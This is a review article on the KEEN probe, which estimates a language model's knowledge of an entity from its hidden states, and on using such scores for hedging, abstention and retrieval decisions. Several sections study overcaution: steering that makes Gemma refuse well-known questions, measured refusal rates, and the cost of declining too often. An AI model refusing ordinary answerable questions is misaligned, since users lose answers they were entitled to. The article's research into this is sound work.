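# Uses of the KEEN probe: hedging, retrieval decisions and targeted fine-tuning

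## How KEEN estimates what a model knows about an entity

KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities) is a small predictor that estimates how much a language model knows about a named person, place, work or organisation. It uses the model's internal activations while the model processes the name, before the model generates any text. Gottesman and Geva (2024) introduced KEEN in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* and suggested that developers could use the estimate to decide when a model should decline to answer, when to look something up for it, and where to train it further. "Knowledge" here means either the share of questions about the entity that the model answers correctly or the share of its claims about the entity that are true.

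The usual way to measure either share is to question the model and mark its answers, which requires an answer key for every entity. KEEN requires answer keys only for the entities in its training set, and can then estimate the share for any other entity from its name alone.

### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. Each layer updates this vector by adding the outputs of self-attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a fully connected network, which processes each token separately. LLaMA2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers, with no labels to show what they represent.

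A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on a model's hidden states without changing the model. If a very simple probe can predict some property, the hidden states must contain information about it in a fairly accessible form. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes in its definition of linear probes that this does not show that the model uses the information.

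Gottesman and Geva had reason to expect that a probe could work from an entity's name alone. Earlier studies of how models recall facts had found that the hidden state at the end of a name contains many of the entity's attributes, and that a linear function can often extract them. The same hidden state might therefore also indicate how many attributes it contains.

### From a name to a score

KEEN puts the entity's name in a fixed prompt, "This document describes [entity]", so that the name doesn't come first in the input, where hidden states often carry biases that could distort the estimate. It then takes the hidden states of the name's last token only, because the model processes text from left to right and no earlier position can reflect the full name. GPT2, for example, splits "Napoleon" into N, ap and oleon, so KEEN uses the hidden states of oleon.

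KEEN takes that token's hidden state from three consecutive layers centred three quarters of the way up the stack. In LLaMA2 7B these are layers 23, 24 and 25. It then applies min-max scaling: for each layer and each position in the vector, it subtracts the smallest value found across a set of entities and divides by the range, so that every number falls between 0 and 1. The average of the three scaled vectors is a single vector, z. The KEEN score is

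σ(θ·z), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is a list of weights, one for each number in z, and θ·z is the weighted sum of those numbers. The function σ turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12.

To set the weights θ, the researchers measured the true share, y, for each training entity and minimized the squared error (y − σ(θ·z))² across the training set. They also tried a version without σ, but its scores bunched in a narrow range around 0.5.

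### The two targets

One version of the probe predicts QA accuracy, the fraction of questions about an entity that the model answers correctly. Another predicts FActScore, a measure that Min and colleagues published in 2023. To compute it, the model writes a biography, a program splits the text into single claims, and a checker marks whether the subject's Wikipedia page supports each one. FActScore is the fraction of claims that the page supports.

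For example, Pythia 12B, one of a family of open research models, correctly answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington, on topics such as his father and religion, for a QA accuracy of 0.67. Its biography of Washington contained 35 claims, 26 of which were supported, for a FActScore of 0.74. The claim that Washington was the first US president counted as supported, but the claim that he studied at the College of William and Mary did not. KEEN has to predict both scores from the model's hidden states for the words "George Washington", without access to the questions or the biography.

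Predicting what share of questions about an entity a model will answer correctly is harder than detecting whether the model has met the entity's name. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, distinguished real entities from invented ones with a probe on the last token of the name. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, found that this kind of signal was at its ceiling in a Polish model with 1.5 billion parameters. Yet under strict marking, the same model gave fully correct answers about none of 42 well-known athletes.

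To measure QA accuracy, Gottesman and Geva sampled 3,472 entities from PopQA, a question set that, according to *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025), covers about 11,000 entities of varying popularity. They wrote templates for 42 kinds of fact and filled them from Wikidata, a public database, which gave about 5.3 questions per entity (the totals in their appendix give about 5.5). Each question came in several phrasings, and the marking was generous because the model got credit if it gave an accepted answer to any of them. They trained the probe on 2,223 entities and tested it on 694 others.

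The score's meaning depends on the mix of questions. Genre questions cover 1,979 of the entities and director questions 1,196, so for many of them "knowledge" largely means knowing the credits of a film or programme. In the published list of templates, the one for place of death is worded as a question about where the subject was born. This is either a misprint or a flaw in the labels of up to 343 entities.

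### How closely the scores match

Gottesman and Geva reported results for six models: GPT2-XL from 2019, and Pythia 6B, Pythia 12B, LLaMA2 7B, LLaMA2 13B and the chat model Vicuna 13B, all from 2023. They also tested Vicuna 7B but left it out of the results because it answered poorly and behaved inconsistently. They tested no newer models.

The main measure is Pearson correlation, which is 0 when two quantities have no straight-line relation and 1 when they lie exactly on a rising line. The authors compared KEEN with three alternatives. The first is popularity, measured by total views of the entity's Wikipedia page. The other two instead apply KEEN's formula to the output of either the last layer's fully connected network or its self-attention, at the last token of the name.

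| Target and model | Popularity | Fully connected | Self-attention | KEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA accuracy, GPT2-XL | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| QA accuracy, Pythia 6B | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| QA accuracy, Pythia 12B | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| QA accuracy, LLaMA2 7B | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| QA accuracy, LLaMA2 13B | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| QA accuracy, Vicuna 13B | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
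| FActScore, Pythia 12B | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| FActScore, Vicuna 13B | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

On QA accuracy, KEEN does best for every model, though it beats self-attention by only 0.04 to 0.08. On FActScore, self-attention ties with KEEN on Pythia 12B and trails it by 0.01 on Vicuna 13B. The paper's claim that both internal alternatives consistently do worse is therefore too strong for FActScore.

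The table probably overstates KEEN's advantage over popularity somewhat. Page views are extremely uneven, so a few very famous entities can distort a straight-line correlation. Gottesman and Geva report in a footnote that they also tried the logarithm of popularity, with a threshold. KEEN stayed ahead, but on Vicuna's FActScore the correlation for popularity rose from 0.37 to 0.65, compared with 0.66 for KEEN. The paper does not give the other logarithmic results.

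The reported significance values imply that the FActScore test sets contain only about 50 people for Pythia and 40 for Vicuna. With 40 people, a correlation of 0.66 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.44 to 0.81, which is far too wide to rank methods whose correlations differ by 0.01. The QA results are much more reliable because they use 694 test entities.

A probe trained only on QA accuracy also predicted FActScore, with correlations of 0.60 for Pythia 12B and 0.62 for Vicuna 13B. The two datasets share almost no entities, so this is good evidence that the probe picks up something more general than skill at one question format. The paper reports a sample of 500 people, but the significance value for Vicuna fits a sample of about 40, so the precision of this result is unclear.

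A close variant of the probe did about as well with the last three layers as with the usual ones. With the first three layers, its correlation with QA accuracy was lower but still 0.50 for Pythia 12B and 0.45 for LLaMA2 7B, compared with 0.64 for both models with the usual layers.

Gottesman and Geva did not compare KEEN with a predictor that uses only the wording of the entity's name, so some unknown part of KEEN's correlation may come from the type of entity. For example, a title ending in "Part 2" indicates a film, and if a model does better on films than on footballers, the name would predict accuracy without using hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) includes a control of this kind for a different probe, on the model Qwen3-1.7B. It fits predictors that use only features of the prompt, and the probe outperforms the one based on word counts.

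### How exact one score is

A developer deciding what to do about one entity needs to know how far off its score is likely to be, which can't be read directly from a correlation across many entities. For LLaMA2 7B, the correlation between KEEN score and QA accuracy is 0.64. Squaring it shows that the score accounts for about 41% of the variance in accuracy between entities. The mean squared error is 0.051, and its square root gives a typical error of about 0.23, so an entity with a score of 0.50 could easily have a measured accuracy of 0.30 or 0.70. For popularity on the same model, the mean squared error is 0.069 and the typical error is 0.26, so KEEN's advantage looks smaller when measured by error than by correlation.

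Some of that error comes from noise in the labels. If a model had an even chance of correctly answering any question about an entity, its measured accuracy over five independent questions would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5), or about 0.22, depending on which questions were in the set. The standard deviation is smaller towards the extremes, falling to 0.13 for an entity on which the model's true rate is 0.9. For entities in the middle of the range, even a perfect estimate of the true rate would miss the label by about as much as KEEN typically does. The published figures are not enough to determine how much of the 0.23 is the probe's own error, but a test set with 50 questions per entity would make this much clearer.

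The scores also cluster towards the middle. In Gottesman and Geva's results for Vicuna 13B, the trend line shows an average score of 0.32 for entities on which the model got every question wrong and 0.68 for those on which it got every question right. Training on squared error produces this pattern whenever the inputs carry limited information, because it penalises a bold wrong guess more than a cautious one. A developer therefore cannot rely on scores near 0 to identify the entities that a model knows nothing about.

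### Stated limits and proposed uses

KEEN gives an entity the same score for every question about it. In the paper's example, the probe may estimate a model's knowledge of Napoleon at 55%, but this doesn't show whether the model will fail when asked which military academy he attended. The paper suggests probes for single aspects of an entity, such as Napoleon's military career, as future work.

The method also assumes that an earlier step has identified the entity. Many questions have no entity, such as one about how exercise affects mental health, and a program that finds names in text adds overhead and complexity. Ambiguous names are another difficulty, which the paper does not discuss. Its test entities include Beck, Reds and Recovery, and the fixed prompt does not indicate which Beck is meant.

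KEEN also needs access to hidden states, which outside users of a closed model do not have. In *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this by using the output of a separate text-embedding model to predict which facts GPT-4o and other models get right. Because this is a different method, its results do not show how KEEN would perform on newer systems.

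Gottesman and Geva listed four possible uses for the score: adding retrieved documents to a query, discarding the query so that the model abstains, giving the model external tools, and finding gaps in its knowledge that call for more training. They analysed how the score relates to hedging, meaning answers such as "I don't know", and how it changes after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of texts. They did not build or test a gate, a rule that uses the score to decide whether to answer, retrieve or abstain.

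## Deciding when a model should hedge or decline to answer

To avoid a wrong answer about an obscure entity, either the model can hedge or a separate program can check a score and decline on the model's behalf. Gottesman and Geva proposed KEEN for the second use, but their experiment concerns hedging.

### Hedging and the KEEN score

Gottesman and Geva asked Vicuna 13B and Pythia 12B questions about each entity and measured the share of replies that contained at least one of twelve phrases. They chose the phrases by reading model replies. Five express doubt or ignorance, such as "I don't know" and "nobody knows", one is "I'm sorry", two are appeals such as "can anyone help me", and four ask for more detail, such as "clarify your question". Only exact wording counted, so "I am unsure" would not count as a hedge. A request for more detail may also reflect an ambiguous name rather than a lack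 of knowledge.

In both models, the KEEN score fell as the share of hedged answers rose. Gottesman and Geva inferred from this that models may hedge based on internal features similar to those KEEN uses, but the correlation doesn't establish that such features cause the hedging.

Part of the correlation also comes from how answers are marked. A reply counts as correct only if it contains an accepted answer, so "I don't know" counts as wrong. If a model hedges on a share h of the questions about an entity and gets a share a of the others right, its QA accuracy is (1 − h) × a. A model that hedges on four questions out of five therefore can't score above 0.2, however much it knows. KEEN is trained to predict this accuracy, so a good KEEN probe should give lower scores to entities on which the model hedges more.

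The link between more hedging and a lower KEEN score isn't quite automatic. A model that hedges on one phrasing of a question and answers another still gets credit, and "I'm not sure, but I think Paris" can count as both a hedge and a correct answer. KEEN's only input is hidden states, so the falling score does show that they contain information that correlates with hedging. That information could be the type of entity, if a model hedges more about people than about films. A better test would compare entities on which the model is equally accurate when it does answer, and check whether the score still falls as hedging rises.

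Pythia is another problem for the causal reading. Gottesman and Geva expected the correlation because developers train models to hedge when uncertain, but nobody trained Pythia to do so. It learned only to predict text from the Pile, a large collection of documents. When Pythia writes "can anyone help me", it may just be continuing the question as a forum post would.

Srinivas and colleagues tested the Pythia family more directly, and their probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so random guessing scores 0.5.) Yet the models they examined gave specific details about invented people and companies in the great majority of cases. Pythia's hidden states contain information about whether a name is familiar, but that information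 has little effect on how cautiously the models write.

### Where "I don't know" answers fall

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) provide a comparison that the KEEN analysis lacks. Their probe scores a question instead of an entity. They averaged the hidden state at the question's last token separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as a "correctness direction". A question's score is its hidden state's position along that direction.

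Some of the six models occasionally answered "I don't know", although the prompt pressed for an answer in a set format. The researchers labelled these replies incorrect, as they did wrong answers, but the "I don't know" questions scored lower along the direction than the questions the model answered wrongly. For example, Mistral 7B answered "I don't know" when asked when a German royal named Victoria was born, and that question had one of the lowest scores. It gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892, ten years too late, and that question had one of the highest scores among those it answered wrongly.

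Both groups had the same label, so the label alone can't explain the gap between them. This is better evidence than KEEN's plot that a correctness probe also picks up a tendency to hedge. The result is still partly circular, because the average for incorrect answers included the "I don't know" questions, which pulled the direction towards them. The researchers describe the result as qualitative, show it for a selection of models and datasets, and did not intervene on the hidden states.

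### Steering a model towards refusal

Researchers can test for a cause by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs and checking whether its answers change. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a hidden state into a small number of active features from a large dictionary. They looked for features that were active at the last token of a name and that separated known from unknown players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the cases in between.

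Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100% for every type of entity, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights cut refusals sharply. With the feature added, the model declined to say where the basketball player LeBron James was born. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The features came from the base model, before chat training, so the researchers suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism for recognising entities.

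The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, so the feature may not have the same effect at its normal strength. Che and Li (2026) tested this on the same features in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*. They reproduced the steering effect, then copied the feature's value from a question about an unknown entity into a matching question about a known one. If the model normally relies on the feature, it should then refuse the second question about as often as the first. Copying the values transferred only a small fraction of the difference between the two questions. Refusals rose substantially only when Che and Li pushed the feature beyond its natural range. The same tests detected an effect for a separate refusal direction, so they were capable of finding one.

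Che and Li also tested directions that, like KEEN's weights, draw on the whole hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the value from an unknown entity strongly affected refusals, but copying in the value from a known entity did little to reduce them. In Gemma 2 2B, copying from a known entity had more effect and copying from an unknown one had little. A weak result doesn't rule out a causal role, because several parts of a model may carry the same information and make up for one another. But it now looks doubtful that KEEN's plot shows how models decide to hedge, at least in general.

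Steering also works least well on confident errors, where abstention would be most useful. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) asked three newer models 4,000 PopQA questions and collected one main answer and five further samples for each. Among questions that a model never got right, they called an error confident if at least four of the five samples repeated the main answer, and uncertain if no more than two did. Steering towards "unknown" raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors but by only 2 to 5 points on confident ones.

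### Models that never refuse

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, separates what a model's hidden states contain from what the model does with it. The dataset has 1,440 Polish entities: 1,200 real athletes, cities, writers and musicians, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia readership, and 240 invented ones. Brzezinka trained familiarity probes on twelve models from four families: Bielik and PLLuM, which are adapted to Polish, and Gemma-4 and Qwen3, which are general multilingual models. For the largest model in each family, the study also collected five answers about each of 320 entities and counted refusals.

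| Model | Refusals, real entities | Refusals, invented entities | Probe AUROC, real against invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 | 0.93 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 533 of 1,200 | 246 of 400 | 0.87 |

Three of the four models never refused, even when asked about people who don't exist, although a probe could identify the invented names from the models' hidden states. A classifier that used only the names' spelling reached 0.79, so spelling may explain some of the probe's success. Qwen3-14B would often have been justified in refusing, because a strict judge marked only 16% of its answers correct even for the most-read tenth of entities.

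Gemma-4-12B's refusals depended on more than a lack of knowledge. It refused 52% to 64% of the time on real people, depending on their profession, and 3% of the time on cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a policy of caution about biographies in addition to the familiarity signal. The result also illustrates the problem with KEEN's hedging plot, since hedging in this model depends heavily on the type of entity.

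Brzezinka then steered Gemma-4-12B, using an older and smaller dataset of 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. The familiarity direction was the average hidden state for the well-known athletes minus the average for the other two groups. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 0.24 to 1.00. Steering towards "familiar" cut the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 0.73 to 0.00, and the model fluently invented biographies instead. Random vectors of the same size never produced a refusal, and they reduced the text to gibberish at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect.

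This shows that the direction can control refusals in one model and one domain. Brzezinka acknowledges that the estimates may be optimistic, because the same athletes were used to build and test the direction. The direction may also encode popularity or the form of the name. The steering acted on every token of the generated answer, so it doesn't show that the way the model normally processes the name determines whether it refuses. Without steering, the familiarity score did not reliably predict which of the obscure and invented athletes Gemma would refuse to discuss. A probe on later layers did, which suggests that the refusal is determined at a later stage.

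### Declining by an outside rule

A rule applied outside the model doesn't require knowing what causes hedging. A program computes the KEEN score and, if it is below a threshold, returns "I don't know" without running the model further. The score only has to predict errors, and the model doesn't have to use the features behind it. The rule could therefore work with Bielik or Qwen3, which never decline on their own.

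The threshold for answering depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, and the chance of a right answer is p, answering is worthwhile when p is greater than c / (1 + c). The threshold is therefore 0.5 when the harm and good are equal and 0.8 when the harm is four times as great. KEEN's scores tend to be too low for the entities a model knows best, so a threshold of 0.8 could block answers about many of them.

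The rule also treats all questions about an entity the same way. If Pythia 12B declined all 12 questions about George Washington, it would avoid four errors but lose eight correct answers. No threshold can separate the questions it answers correctly from those it gets wrong.

KEEN is harder to use when the underlying model is already too cautious, because a refusal counts as a failure to know in KEEN's training labels. A probe trained on a model like Gemma-4-12B would probably give low scores to writers and athletes partly because the model declines to discuss them, and the outside rule would then repeat that caution. Developers could reduce the problem by measuring accuracy only on the questions that the model answers, or by prompting the model to guess.

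Sadeghi and Becker used a probe to select questions, then used steering to make the model more likely to abstain on only those questions. They required the method to keep at least 80% of the extra abstention on uncertain errors and to cut unwanted abstention on questions the model would have answered correctly by at least half. The probe protected correct answers, but only Qwen3.5-9B met both requirements.

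### Hedge words and less specific answers

Declining is a blunt response when a model has partial knowledge. The model can instead answer and state its confidence. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, a 2026 paper on conflicts between a model's knowledge and a supplied text, a Qwen model's answers from its own knowledge were right 80% of the time with words such as "certainly", 42% with "I believe" or "likely", and 28% with "not sure" or "possibly". These words indicated how accurate the answers were, but the model used none of them in 67% of its answers. A Llama model's accuracy followed the same order, and it used none of these words in 29% of its answers.

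Srinivas and colleagues propose that the model give a less specific answer instead. They call this a Gricean retreat, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as needed but assert only what they have grounds for. A model that can't name the Australian state where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born could still say "Australia", which is true and more useful than a refusal.

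The Pythia models rarely did this. To check whether this was only because of how they began their answers, the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to a false specific ending and a true general one. The smaller models gave the general ending a higher probability, but the larger ones gave the specific ending a higher probability, and more background text about the person widened that gap. A second probe could predict, before the model wrote its answer, whether the answer would be specific or general. The researchers suggest training or steering models so that this choice depends on how familiar the entity is, but they have not tested the idea. Their evidence covers eight kinds of fact and one family of older models.

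KEEN doesn't show how general a model's answer should be. The grading it relies on accepts some answers at different levels of detail, such as "France" for Napoleon's birthplace, so a high score may partly reflect knowledge of such broad answers.

### The cost of declining too often

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 25 models declined questions about randomly chosen Wikidata entities. Each question asked for a short overview and three specific facts. OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the time, while GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the time. These models all date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

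Declining more often can reduce bad answers without reducing good ones. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a reply that matched the entity's Wikipedia description for 38.8% of questions. Llama declined 31% and gave a mismatched reply to 30%, while Gemma declined under 3% and gave a mismatched reply to 59%. An automatic filter judged the replies and agreed with human judges 79% of the time.

Among stronger models, a high refusal rate brings less benefit. GPT-5 declined 10% of questions and GPT-5-mini declined 50%, yet about 8% of the answers each model gave failed to match the entity. GPT-5 could therefore answer far more questions at the same level of reliability. The scoring partly hides this difference because an abstention earns one of three possible points. Declining gained GPT-5-mini nearly 17 percentage points before an adjustment for difficulty, and its final score was 50%.

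As Brzezinka notes, a rule based on familiarity also makes the model decline more often on little-known entities, so people asking about small towns or minor writers get fewer answers than people asking about celebrities. Robertson and colleagues recommend "constructive abstention", in which the model declines but tells the user where to find reliable information.

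## Deciding when to look information up

When a model probably can't answer a question, a program can fetch relevant documents and add them to the prompt instead of declining to answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes this as the default way to give a model knowledge that isn't in its weights. But retrieval takes time, and a misleading document can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so it may be better to retrieve only for some questions.

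Gottesman and Geva suggested using the KEEN score to decide when a model should look information up, but they ran no retrieval experiment. Nobody appears to have published a test of this use since. The closest systems are CtrlA and X-Router. *Test-time Corpus Feedback* (2025) describes CtrlA as probing a model's internal activity to time its retrieval, and *Beyond the Query* (2026) says X-Router uses small probes to choose between retrieval and reasoning.

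### How the gate would work and what it would cost

A program would find the entity in the user's question, put its name into KEEN's fixed prompt and run the model once to get a score. If the score was below a threshold, the program would search a document collection and add the results to the question. Otherwise the model would answer from memory. For a question that names two entities, the developer would need a rule for combining the scores, such as using the lower one.

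Gottesman and Geva estimate that questioning a model about an entity takes 5.3 to 27 times as much computing as KEEN. The model runs once for each token it writes, and they assume one to five runs per answer. With an average of 5.3 questions per entity, that makes 5.3 to 27 runs, while KEEN needs one. Training the probe took 1 to 20 minutes on a single data-centre chip, depending on the model. That excludes collecting the model's answers to the 12,324 training questions.

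This comparison suits a developer who wants to survey what a model knows about many entities. Most of the saving disappears in deployment, where a user asks one question. The alternative to KEEN is then to draft one answer, which takes one to five runs by the same count. KEEN also needs its own run because its prompt differs from the user's question, and the program has to detect the entity's name first.

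The developer can avoid computing KEEN scores during each query by computing them in advance. A score depends only on the entity's name and the model, so the program would only have to detect the name and look up its score in a table. The developer would need to recompute the table whenever the model changed.

Skipping a search may not save much time either. In *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) timed a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. One search before the reasoning began raised the average time per question from 12.4 to 13.2 seconds, so skipping every search would save about 6%. For models like this, the better reason to skip a search is to avoid bad documents.

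### Low knowledge and benefit from retrieval

The benefit of retrieval for an entity is the model's accuracy with retrieval minus its accuracy without it. KEEN estimates only the accuracy without it. In this invented example, the scores are perfect and the threshold is 0.50:

| Entity | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Benefit | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | Retrieve |
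| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Answer from memory |

The gate retrieves only for A, which gains less than B. If users ask about both equally often, average accuracy rises from 0.45 to 0.475. Retrieving only for B would raise it to 0.60 with the same number of searches.

To see when a threshold would work, let a be the accuracy without retrieval, f the share of wrong answers that retrieval fixes, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

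benefit = (1 − a)f − ab.

If f and b were the same for every entity, the benefit would fall steadily as a rose, and retrieval would help whenever a was less than f / (f + b). With f at 0.5 and b at 0.1, the threshold would be 0.83. In the example above, if retrieval spoils no correct answers, it fixes 7% of the wrong answers about A and 75% of those about B. KEEN can't detect this difference directly because it has no access to the document collection.

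In real data, f and b do seem to vary. Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, tested ten models, up to GPT-4, on 14,837 questions. For each question, they counted how often facts about the entity, and facts of the kind asked about, appeared in Wikipedia. Retrieval generally helped every model with obscure facts about obscure entities, which supports a gate like KEEN's. It was least reliable for rarely mentioned facts about popular entities. For these, a standard keyword search returned a passage containing the answer less than 60% of the time, because so many other passages mentioned the same entity.

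A bad passage can also make a model wrong on a question it would otherwise answer correctly. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that George H. W. Bush attended Yale, but changed its answer to Texas A&M when the search returned a passage about his presidential library, which is on that university's campus. If Bush had a high KEEN score, the gate would have prevented this error. It would also have blocked retrieval for questions about obscure facts of his life that the model couldn't answer on its own.

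Maekawa and colleagues then used both counts to decide when to retrieve, which improved accuracy by up to 10.1%. But deciding when to retrieve may help less when the search is better. Two search systems trained on question answering found the answer more often than the models could recall it, for both popular and obscure facts. The experiments used only the top passage, and the models are now old.

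A high score can also mislead when the facts have changed. A model may answer most questions about a football club correctly and still need to look up last night's result.

### Predicting the benefit itself

In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) trained predictors to estimate the benefit of retrieval instead of accuracy. They used two models, with 8 and 10 billion parameters, and three sets of factual questions. They measured the benefit as the logarithm of the ratio of answer quality with retrieval to quality without it, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as one from 0.4 to 0.8. Retrieval helped on average, but when one of the models used keyword search, retrieval lowered quality on more than 30% of the questions in HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from two documents. Many of the changes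 in either direction were close to zero.

Predictors that used only word statistics from the question and the document collection had correlations of about 0 to 0.1 with the benefit of retrieval. These predictors use no information from the model, so their weak results don't count against KEEN. A predictor based on the model's hidden states did much better, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.61. One half of it estimates answer quality from the question alone, roughly as KEEN does for an entity, and the other half estimates quality from the question with the retrieved passages. Because the predictor needs those passages, it can keep bad ones out of the prompt but can't be used to skip the search.

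Dado and colleagues retrieved information only when this predictor predicted a benefit. The table shows average answer quality, as judged by GPT-4o, for the larger model with keyword search. "Best possible" means always choosing the better of the two answers.

| Question set | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Use the predictor | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.380 | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.558 |
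| HotpotQA | 0.317 | 0.525 | 0.530 | 0.587 |
| TriviaQA | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.782 | 0.821 |

Even a perfect gate would raise quality by only 0.06 to 0.08 over always retrieving. The predictor achieved about a third of that gain on TriviaQA and less than a third on every other set. With a stronger search system, the predictor had a smaller advantage over always retrieving, and in a few settings it did slightly worse. A KEEN gate is worth using for accuracy only if it also beats always retrieving.

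A developer could also train KEEN's probe on the measured benefit of retrieval. The formula would have to change, because that benefit is negative when retrieval does harm, and σ can't produce a negative number.

### A familiarity gate and methods that read the answer

Brzezinka compared a KEEN-like probe with methods that let the model answer first. The probe reads the last token of a short question about the entity. It was trained to separate real names from invented ones, not to predict accuracy. The test used the same four models and 320 entities as the refusal counts. It measured how well each method could be used to choose which questions to answer, and did not include retrieval.

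The probe separated real from invented entities with an AUROC between 0.859 and 0.934. On each model, its AUROC was at least 0.14 higher than that of any method based on the generated answer.

The methods ranked differently when the task was to avoid wrong answers. To measure average selective error, Brzezinka sorted the entities from most to least trusted, computed the error rate among the first one, the first two and so on, and averaged these rates. A lower average is better. For example, if a method places two correctly answered entities above two wrongly answered ones, the error rates are 0, 0, 0.33 and 0.50, and the average is 0.21. The reverse order gives 0.79.

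The first column of figures below averages all four models. The second leaves out Gemma-4-12B, the only model that refused to answer, and is calculated from Brzezinka's results for each model.

| Method | What it needs | Four models | Without Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Five answers | 0.708 | 0.817 |
| MIND | One answer | 0.737 | 0.864 |
| EigenTrack | One answer | 0.742 | 0.862 |
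| D²HScore | One answer | 0.773 | 0.895 |
| Familiarity probe | No answer | 0.797 | 0.825 |
| Answer everything | – | 0.835 | 0.914 |

Semantic entropy measures how much five sampled answers differ in meaning. The next three methods examine the hidden states of a single answer, and Brzezinka had to adapt them for this test.

Across all four models, every method that read the answer beat the probe. But the automatic judge marked about 88% of Gemma's refusals as factually correct, so a method could do well on Gemma by detecting refusals. Without Gemma, the probe came close to semantic entropy and beat the other three methods. When Brzezinka removed the refusals from Gemma's results, Gemma was wrong on 90% of the remaining entities, and no method sorted them usefully.

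The probe's improvement over answering everything is small, partly because these models got most of the entities wrong. It's also unclear whether the probe beats a simple table of page views. Brzezinka writes that it does for Bielik-11B, but gives average selective errors of 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for page views, which would make page views better.

### Scoring the question instead of the entity

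A probe on the full question can give different scores to an easy and a hard question about Bush, and it needs no program to detect names. It can also use the hidden states that the model already computes when it processes the question, so it adds almost no computation if the model then answers from memory. Its scores can't be computed in advance because users' questions vary too much.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used probes of this kind to choose between models for maths problems. A separate probe for each model or reasoning setting was trained to predict its chance of success, p. A router then picked the option with the highest value of p − λc, where c is the option's cost on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ is the weight given to cost. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this matched the 92% accuracy of the strongest option at about 70% lower cost.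 On AIME 2025, a harder set of only 30 problems, the saving was 37%.

The same rule could control retrieval. One probe would predict success from memory, another would predict success with retrieval, and the program would search when the difference exceeded the weighted cost. That difference would estimate the benefit of retrieval, which a single KEEN score doesn't. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test retrieval or questions about entities, so it isn't clear how well their results would apply here.

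Probes may also work less well on models that reason at length. For GPT-oss-20B, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy on maths from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort, so the model still encoded much of the information, but in a form that was harder for a linear probe to extract.

The gate in *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) instead has the model write a short draft without documents, and retrieves if the draft's token probabilities indicate enough uncertainty. This takes a little more compute than only reading the question, but far less than writing a full answer.

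### Retrieving during reasoning

All these gates trigger or skip retrieval before the model has identified the facts it needs. For example, one question in the study by Guo and colleagues asks who directed the Best Picture winner from the year the Berlin Wall fell. The question doesn't name the film that the model needs to look up, so KEEN could score only the Berlin Wall, which the model can probably answer questions about accurately.

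Guo and colleagues built a system that decides after each reasoning step whether to search. A trained policy makes this decision using the reasoning so far and three signals: the model's stated confidence, how well the document collection covers the entities in that step, and how much alternative continuations agree.

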